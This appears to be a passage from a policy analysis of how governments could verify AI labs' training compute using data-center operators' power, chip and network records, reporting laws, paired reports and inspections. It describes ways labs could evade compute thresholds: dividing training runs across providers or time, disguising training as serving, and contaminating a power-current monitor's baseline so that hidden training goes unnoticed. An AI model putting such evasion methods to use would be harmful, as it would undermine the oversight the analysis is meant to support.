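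Claims about a training run's size and dates are the easiest to check. If a lab declared a run on 20,000 chips, and the operator's records showed power falling on 60,000 chips each time one server failed, the lab would have to explain the difference. The operator could also test fairly easily a claim that a cluster only serves users, by looking for heavy computing that continued when outside traffic was low. Records would be weaker evidence of whether a month of training was one run or several, because a lab may stop a job, change its settings and continue from the last checkpoint. They would be almost useless for checking what data a model learned from or what the lab intended to do with the model.

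A lab's declaration and an operator's records can differ even when nobody has lied. In the reinforcement learning example, a lab that counted only updates to the model would declare 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, while the operator would estimate 1.2 × 10²⁶ from its chip records. A government would need to define which operations to count before it could use the comparison. To find the cause of any gap, it would also need to ask for the number of chips and the dates as well as the total.

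*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a stricter check on one NVIDIA H200. The verifier records the electric current that the GPU draws during the declared work, in this case serving a small language model and sitting idle, then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. This method doesn't need examples of forbidden work, so it doesn't depend on guessing how someone might disguise training. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with the declared serving, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

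The monitor's weakness is the original recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm was on almost whenever the GPU was idle, so the verifier would notice the mistake. When the recording included a little training, the monitor could later miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Training in only about 5% of the part of the recording that sets the alarm level was enough to hide one of the test runs completely. A verifier can test the monitor by running known training, but that doesn't reveal every such failure. In this case, the monitor still caught ordinary training and missed only training that ran alongside declared work.

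To learn from its ordinary records what a lab's serving cluster normally looks like, an operator would also need to know that the cluster was only serving while the data was collected. It could perhaps collect this data while testing new machines with a standard program, before the lab's own work began. The method suits only clusters where the lab has declared that it does no training. Where training is permitted, the size of the run matters, and an alarm for anything that resembles training doesn't measure it.

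### Compute structuring

A lab could accurately declare its work to every operator and still stay below a compute threshold at each one. For example, if three providers each hosted 4 × 10²⁵ operations of one training run, each could truthfully report a job below 10²⁶ operations, although the run totaled 1.2 × 10²⁶. Dividing or altering a workload to avoid regulation is called compute structuring, after the financial practice of breaking a large payment into small ones so that the bank doesn't report it. Seferis and Fist describe three forms. A lab could divide a run in time, with each part continuing from the model the last one produced, perhaps under a different account or provider. It could divide the run in space, with several clusters training copies of the model at once and exchanging updates. It could also disguise training as another kind of workload.

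Seferis and Fist propose a way to detect a training run that has been divided into smaller workloads. First, each provider compares a workload with three limits: total operations, operations per second, and the bandwidth between servers. A workload above all three counts as training, and one above any of them counts as potential training. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest a limit of 10²⁴ total operations for a single workload, so that providers also detect the parts of a divided run. Second, someone adds up all of a customer's suspicious workloads, including those that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the total or the combined speed is too high, the customer is inspected.

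Tracking speed matters because a developer has limited time to finish a model. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, and they would consider the problem solved if evading the rules took three years or more, because the model would be out of date by then. They also argue that a developer can't defeat the method by adding fake activity to a training run, because this doesn't remove the computing that training needs.

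Rahman and Tajdari are less confident. They think structuring can be detected only if each provider can reliably recognize training on its own machines, and that the defense fails if customers can disguise it. Both positions are reasonable because they rest on different meanings of "detect". Seferis and Fist's limits depend on a workload's size, so they would catch a disguised run, but also nearly everything else a large lab does. Spreading 10²⁶ operations over three years takes only about 3,100 H100s at 34% utilization, and Abilene has over 300 times that capacity. Every major dedicated cluster would always be due for inspection, whether it was training or serving. To narrow the list, a government would need the kind of classifier that Rahman and Tajdari have tested.

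The proposal rests on assumptions, and Seferis and Fist have not tested it on a provider's records. One assumption is that providers verify their customers' identities and share reports with each other or with a central body. Otherwise, nobody could add up the parts of a workload. They consider sharing reports technically simple and expect the main obstacle to be political, since the providers may be in countries that don't cooperate.

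Their stated failure case is training that needs almost no communication between sites. The experiments they cite reduced communication about 500-fold, but with models of at most a billion parameters on four servers. They argue that a very large model's remaining traffic would still be noticeable, because it would recur at regular intervals from a cluster that should otherwise be quiet. In the two-site example in the section on networks, a 70-billion-parameter model needed 56 gigabits a second in each direction. A 500-fold reduction would leave about 0.1 gigabits a second for that model and about 3 for a model with 2 trillion parameters. An operator could probably detect the larger model's traffic on a cluster used only for training, but would have more difficulty if the cluster was also serving millions of users.

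A match wouldn't prove that a lab had tried to evade anything, because ordinary moves between providers would leave the same records. The central body would have to ask the lab why it had divided the run.

Direct leases of chips and buildings also weaken the assumption that fewer than ten providers matter, because they make it unclear who the provider is. If the lab administers the servers itself, it would have to report its own workloads to the body looking for structuring. The landlord could supply an independent record of the site's power use, but would not know which other sites had worked on the same model.

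## Whether an operator's report would be meaningful

Whether an operator's report is meaningful depends on what a government wants to learn from it. The four main questions about a dedicated cluster are how much computing capacity it has, how much of that capacity the customer used, what kind of work the customer ran, and which model the work produced and with what safeguards. An official planning the electricity grid may need only the first two answers, but an official who wants to know whether a lab tested its new model's ability to help with biological weapons needs the fourth, which even a perfect count of the lab's chips would not provide.

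The table shows who has each answer and who had to give it to a government in the US or the EU in late 2026.

| Question | Who holds the answer | Duties on operators | Duties on labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much capacity exists? | Whoever owns or runs the servers; a landlord knows only the power supply | EU: power rating of the computing equipment, yearly | None |
| How much was used? | Operator for energy and hours; lab for operations per model | EU: energy and data traffic, yearly | EU: operations, training time and energy for each model |
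| What kind of work was it? | Lab; operator can sometimes infer it | None | EU: how the lab trained each model |
| Which model, with what safeguards? | Lab | None | EU; California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 |

No law in force in either place appears to require an operator to report what its customer trains. Operators only have to report on electricity and data traffic, and only the EU requires this.

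### Reporting laws and proposals

The US came closest to covering both operators and labs in September 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. The same duty would have applied to anyone acquiring, developing or coming to possess a cluster with links faster than 300 gigabits a second and a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations a second. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer.

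Under these two thresholds, a lab might have had to report a training run even though the company that owned the cluster had nothing to report. The cluster threshold, a peak of 10²⁰ operations a second, is about 101,000 H100s doing 16-bit work. At 34% utilization, a cluster just under that limit could complete a 10²⁶-operation run in about 34 days.

Also, only a lab could answer most of the questions. They covered training plans, ownership and protection of model weights, and safety test results. BIS called the information "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", which is a reason to ask about models rather than buildings. An operator reporting a cluster could have given its location and computing power, and perhaps described its security, but little else.

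AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the proposal *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as not finalized. The executive order behind it was repealed two months after AGORA collected its copy. The Biden administration had also tied reporting to chip exports in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, providers in most countries could exceed their chip limit if they met security standards and accepted strict reporting rules. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains that Commerce later told its officials not to enforce that rule. Freifeld (2026) reports for Reuters that the department withdrew another planned rule on chip exports in March 2026. A week earlier, the department had said that any new rules would not resemble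 Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing to train a very large model, assess whether those customers intended to train one, and keep records for seven years. SB 53, which he signed a year later, covers only developers. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of them must publish a safety framework, and all must report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

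The EU's AI Act also puts its duties on the developer. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document how they trained each model, including the number of operations, the training time and the energy used, and give the documentation to the Commission on request. If training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules since August 2026.

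### The case for operator reporting

Heim and colleagues note that governments already rely on private companies to help enforce rules on their customers. Airlines check passengers' identities, and banks keep records of payments and watch for money laundering. Providers of computing power are well placed to do something similar. There are far fewer of them than banks, most serve several AI companies, and they already collect records for billing and maintenance. They can also tell which customers use enough computing to matter, so a government could leave small companies alone.

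Heim and colleagues distinguish between keeping records and reporting them. In many cases the provider would keep the records and hand them over only when an existing law required it, for example in response to a warrant. Automatic reports would make sense for large training runs. They compare the checks to selective tax audits, in which the authorities examine a few cases closely. If an AI system later caused harm, the stored records could help investigators trace who had built it. A provider could also refuse to start a very large run until the lab proved that it had notified the government.

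Heim and colleagues mean all this to complement rules on developers, and they describe their paper as a conceptual model rather than a finished policy. For dedicated clusters, the argument depends on five premises:

1. There is an operator distinct from the lab.
2. The operator's records answer the question that the government is asking.
3. The records stay reliable if the lab doesn't cooperate.
4. The operator may lawfully disclose them.
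5. They add something to what the lab reports itself.

### Clusters without a separate operator

The first premise is false for some of the largest developers. Google, Meta and SpaceX all train models on clusters they run themselves. Heim and colleagues anticipate this and argue that a company should not avoid a rule by labeling its computing as internal use. The rule would then cover these companies, but they would still be reporting on their own training.

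At a leased site like the one in Kentucky, the landlord is independent of the lab but may know little more than how much power each hall draws. A law could therefore require each company to report on the layers it runs, whatever its title. The landlord would report power, and whoever administers the servers would report chips and their use. Dietrich (2025) recommends the same approach for European energy reporting in *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*, an analysis for the Uptime Institute. The company that operates the computing equipment would report its capacity directly to the authorities, so the landlord would no longer have to collect the figures.

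This would make clear who has to report, but at a lab-managed site most of the report would come from the lab. The premise therefore holds for the clusters that CoreWeave and Oracle run for other companies, but at many leased buildings it holds only for the power supply. A law that applied only to outside operators would give labs another reason to run their own clusters.

### What Europe learned from energy reporting

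The EU has already tested the second premise on a simpler subject. Since 2024, it has required operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to file an annual report. The report covers the equipment's power rating and energy use, the site's water use, any heat it supplies to others, the capacity of the servers and storage, and the amount of data entering and leaving. Operators do not have to report what the computing was for. If they struggle to provide these figures, they are unlikely to do better with questions about training.

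Because colocation operators have to report on servers that their tenants own, the European Commission lets them use some estimates and figures from other companies. In the first two rounds, a colocation operator that lacked data on server and storage capacity could estimate it, as long as it stated what share of the floor area the figures covered. It may also extrapolate from equipment that makes up at least 90% of the power rating of the new servers or storage. For data traffic, it can use figures from its customers or from telecom companies.

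The first round of reporting left large gaps. The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which consultants prepared, counted reports from 770 data centers, or about 35% of an estimated 2,199. Six countries supplied no usable data. The true compliance rate is unknown because some of the 2,199 were probably too small to be required to report. Some causes were ordinary problems with a new system, such as unfinished national databases and a confusing website. But the consultants also found that colocation operators may not have their tenants' performance data, and that service agreements and confidentiality clauses may stop them from sharing the data they have.

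About 97% of the reports that arrived gave a usable figure for total energy consumption. The consultants also tried to work out how heavily each site had used its equipment. They calculated full-load hours, the time a site would have to run at full power to use the energy it reported, but about 31% of the results were missing or implausible. Many were below 50 hours, and others were above 8,760, the number of hours in a year. This measure is the closest the European data come to answering the second question, how much of the capacity a customer used.

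The measure of server capacity was worse still for AI. It is based on a benchmark for ordinary servers, and the consultants warned that it may have been too vague and could not capture the performance of GPU servers. Dietrich says that Equinix, a large colocation company, asked its tenants for this figure but wrongly defined it as work per watt instead of work per second. Another operator considered sending its tenants a general letter and hoping that nobody would reply.

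Defenders of operator reporting could fairly answer that a dedicated cluster is easier to describe than an ordinary colocation building, because it has one main customer and often only one or two types of chip. An operator that repairs 50,000 identical GPUs knows how many it has and can report the number without a benchmark. The Commission was also planning to make the website reject impossible values, which would remove many of the errors in the European data.

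*Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water* (Hale, 2026) reports that most were still withholding their electricity and water figures in October 2026. In September, the Commission proposed a public rating for each data center above 500 kilowatts, and it expects the first labels in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* explains that the labels will use data operators already report. Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticizes the draft for ignoring the efficiency of the computing equipment. More than two years after the rules began, Europe is still deciding how to describe what happens inside the servers, and the law firm Philip Lee notes that a later review may consider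 adding an efficiency measure for the equipment.

The second premise therefore holds for capacity and energy if the law specifies the right units. A count of chips by type would be much more useful than a power rating or a general server benchmark. The premise holds only partly for the kind of work, which an operator has to infer from power, network and chip records. It fails for the model and its safeguards.

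### Tenants' refusals and operators' conflicts of interest

An operator's meters and switches keep recording even if the lab doesn't cooperate, which is the main technical argument for the third premise. But Europe's experience shows that a powerful customer can still prevent a report. Dietrich writes that several hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, refused to give their data to the EU's database or to their landlords, and told the landlords not to report on any building where they were the only tenant. Hyperscalers and other large customers also rejected contract clauses that would have required them to supply data. Some believed, wrongly in his view, that only the landlord was responsible for complying with the law.

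Dietrich relies on conversations with operators and industry groups, and he doesn't name the hyperscalers. If his account is right, it is a serious warning, because buildings with a single tenant are the closest European equivalent to dedicated clusters. The landlord could have read its own electricity meter without help and had a legal duty to report, but it depended on its tenant's business.

AI operators depend on their customers even more heavily. According to the SpaceX prospectus that Willison quotes, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which equals about 35 minutes of that rent. If a reporting law had fines of that size, an operator could lose far more by angering its customer than by failing to report.

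Investments create a second conflict of interest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own stakes in Anthropic and buy its products. Forlini reports that Google could provide $20 billion in infrastructure financing in 2026 and Amazon could provide $15 billion. A company whose report led a government to delay Anthropic's next model would reduce the value of its own investment.

Rivalry has the opposite effect, because Google and SpaceX compete with Anthropic and might gain from a report that caused it trouble. They might gain more from the information itself. Anthropic already warns in its filing that its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its business. A law requiring them to monitor its clusters more closely would give them a legal reason to collect that kind of information. This is a better objection than a general appeal to secrecy, because the harm would occur even if every report were accurate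 and the government never leaked one.

Banks also report on customers who pay them, so a conflict of interest doesn't make reporting useless. A law could impose larger fines and prevent the operator's own AI researchers from seeing the records. It could also focus on figures that other companies can confirm. The chip vendor knows roughly how many chips it delivered, and a utility or gas supplier knows how much energy it sold. Comparing those figures with the operator's report could reveal an omission as large as 40,000 GPUs.

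An operator's judgment about what its GPUs were doing is harder to check than its counts and meter readings. If operators have to report any work that "appears to be" undeclared training, one that wants to protect its customer can decide that the evidence is too weak, while a rival can decide that the same evidence is strong enough. The third premise is fairly sound for counts and meter readings but much weaker for classifications. A government would do better to ask operators for the measurements and do the classification itself.

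### Confidentiality and privacy

Compulsory reporting would remove most of the contractual problem with the fourth premise, since contracts such as CoreWeave's with OpenAI allow disclosures that the law requires. The law would need to list precisely what operators must report.

The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that provide computing services to the public from voluntarily giving the government records about a customer, with exceptions for consent, emergencies and formal legal demands. Lawyers could argue about whether a cluster reserved for one lab is a service "to the public". Congress could settle the question in a reporting law, but a state could not override the federal restriction. A simple solution would be to make the lab's consent to disclosure a condition of renting a large cluster.

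Europe's main data protection law covers information about people. Heim and colleagues point out that it restricts data about companies less, so a report that a lab used 50,000 chips for three months should raise few difficulties. But a full list of jobs could contain the names of the engineers who submitted them, and a chatbot's traffic records could contain users' internet addresses. A government that asked only for totals would avoid most of these problems and lose little, since names and addresses would rarely help it assess a training run.

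Labs also have to trust the government to protect what it receives. The US bureau called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it. A list of the largest clusters, with details of their security, would help anyone who wanted to steal a model. The bureau promised to treat answers as confidential under the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law its proposal relied on.

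The EU made a similar promise about energy reports, requiring the Commission and national governments to keep figures for individual sites confidential. The Netherlands nevertheless passed a law to publish the data it received, and Dietrich writes that operators feared other countries would follow. Some of the tenants who refused to report cited confidentiality.

Secrecy also has critics. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) objects that officials are withholding environmental figures for Europe's AI data centers from the public. The Aarhus Convention is a treaty on access to environmental information. Other journalists, including Schmidt and Joyner (2026) in *Revealed*, have produced their own estimates for thousands of planned and existing projects. The argument for publishing is strongest for electricity and water, because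 neighbors share the supply. It is weaker for a lab's training schedule, which would interest competitors more than neighbors.

### What operators could add to labs' own reports

An operator doesn't know most of what SB 53 requires a lab to disclose. The lab has to explain how it assesses catastrophic risks and what it found, and the operator's records of power and network traffic can't show whether it assessed those risks well. If governments care mainly about safeguards, they could reasonably decide that an additional report from the operator isn't worth the trouble.

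The fifth premise is stronger where the lab reports a quantity. EU guidelines from July 2025 let developers estimate a model's training compute with the same formula that operators can use for compute accounting. An operator that owns the servers could therefore calculate an upper limit for the lab's figure, and often check whether the claimed dates were plausible. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to report the number of operations, so the operator would have less to check under that law.

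The EU's energy reports cover only buildings in the EU, while its AI Act covers models sold there, wherever the developer trained them. If OpenAI trained a model in Texas and sold it in the EU, the EU would have OpenAI's account of the training but no energy report from the site. To compare the two, the EU would need an agreement with the US government or would have to make such a report a condition of selling the model.

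Operators' reports could be most useful when a lab reports nothing. SB 53 covers a developer once it has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but state officials have no independent way of knowing that this has happened. This doesn't matter much for companies as well known as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it matters more for a little-known or foreign company that rents a large cluster and never announces a model. Heim and colleagues note that the repealed US order would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models.

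Such cases may become more common as computing gets cheaper. The whole Abilene site could complete 10²⁶ operations in a few days, so a customer could pass the threshold within a few months at a much smaller site. A government could learn from an operator's report which companies to ask, even if the report contained nothing about their models.

### Paired reports

In a system of paired reports, the lab and the operator would report separately on the same cluster, and a government agency would compare the reports. No country appears to have tried this for AI training. The table shows one way the reporting could be divided between the lab and the operator.

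| Subject | Operator reports | Lab reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Type, number and dates in service | Number used in each large training run |
| Activity | Energy by hall, and chip activity if available | Start, end and long pauses of each run |
| Amount of computing | Upper limit for the whole cluster | Operations used for each model |
| Model and safeguards | Nothing | Model, safety tests and protections |

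Suppose a lab declares one run on 40,000 H100s for 50 days. At 34% utilization, that is about 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations, below a threshold of 10²⁶. The operator reports that the lab had 100,000 H100s in service during those 50 days and that all the halls drew close to full power. If the other 60,000 chips belonged to the same run, it used about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and the lab should have reported it. They may instead have been answering users' questions. The agency could not tell which from the operator's report, but it could ask the lab what those chips were doing.

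Tax authorities have long made this kind of comparison. The US tax agency has estimated that people misreport about 6% of income such as dividends and interest, which the payer also reports, and about 55% of income with little or no reporting by others. The two kinds of income differ in other ways, so reporting by others probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But people who know the agency has the payer's figure have an obvious reason to be careful with their own.

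The time needed to report would depend on how much detail the agency wanted. For its 2024 proposal, the US bureau expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated a total of 5,000 hours of work a year, or about 330 each for 15 companies. Paired reports would add operators to the number of companies reporting. In a very small survey on the European energy reports, about 40% of respondents needed less than two hours and another 40% needed more than eight. The agency would have the harder task, because it would need engineers who could tell a suspicious difference from an ordinary one.

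Heim and colleagues propose that the provider check the lab's declaration. Having the lab and the provider report separately to the government would be better for labs that rent from competitors, since the provider would not see what the lab had declared. Dietrich's proposal for energy data includes a way to match such reports using an anonymous identifier for each data center. The US administration seems unlikely to adopt anything similar soon, given its objections to Biden's rules.

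### Minimum records in every contract

Paired reports work only if the operator has kept records to report from. A law could therefore require every contract for a large cluster to let the operator keep a few records for a fixed period. These might include the number of chips of each type, the dates when servers entered and left service, the power each hall drew, and the total traffic through the main switches. In a building lease, the landlord would keep the power records and the lab or its contractor would keep the rest.

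Storing the readings would cost little, though some operators would need to buy faster meters. A site with 20 halls that took two power readings a second in each hall would produce about 1.3 billion readings a year. At 16 bytes each, they would take up about 20 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. The EU's energy rules already require operators to record where and how they took each measurement and to keep that information for at least ten years.

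The main drawback would be reduced confidentiality. A lab that agreed to fast power readings would enable its operator to recognize training, and the lab could not easily check that the operator used the readings only for the required report. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the operator to encrypt the detailed readings so that only the government could open them, and to use hourly averages for its own business.

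Large tenants would probably oppose the requirement, since they rejected milder clauses in Europe that covered only energy and computing capacity. An operator that insisted on such terms alone might lose the contract to one that didn't, so some operators might prefer a law that bound all of them. They would still object to reporting figures they can't easily obtain. EUDCA's *Draft delegated act on a Union rating scheme for data centres* says that even data traffic is difficult to report, so a reporting list for AI clusters would need to specify which equipment supplies each number.

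### Audits and inspections

An auditor can examine records that neither company has to send to the government. At the operator, the auditor could count a sample of servers, compare the repair log with the inventory, and check that the meters covered every power supply. At the lab, the auditor could read the job list, find the training code for a declared run, and ask the engineers about it. Of these remedies, only the lab visit could provide an independent answer to the question about the model and its safeguards.

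Governments already have some of the necessary powers. The Defense Production Act, as the US bureau described it, authorizes the president to inspect a company's records and premises and to take sworn testimony. The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from a developer and evaluate a general-purpose model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Neither power was designed for routine checks on data centers.

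US inspections would also need a way for companies to object. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest lists to the police on demand, because hotels could not have a neutral official review the demand before they faced a penalty for refusing. An operator holding customer records is in a similar position. A review takes time, so the law would have to require the company to preserve its records in the meantime.

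Inspections would cost more per site than any other remedy. Inspectors would need to understand both data centers and AI training, and people who do are in great demand at the companies being inspected. Inspectors would also see some of the industry's most valuable secrets, so a lab might accept a visit from a government laboratory with strict security but refuse one from an accounting firm that also worked for its competitors.

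A government could limit the cost of inspections by carrying out few of them and choosing only some of the sites at random. Comparing the lab's report with the operator's would help it choose the others, because an unexplained difference of 60,000 chips is a better reason for a visit than a general impression that a cluster is large. Some visits would still need to be random, since a lab and an operator that both wanted to hide a training run could agree on matching reports.
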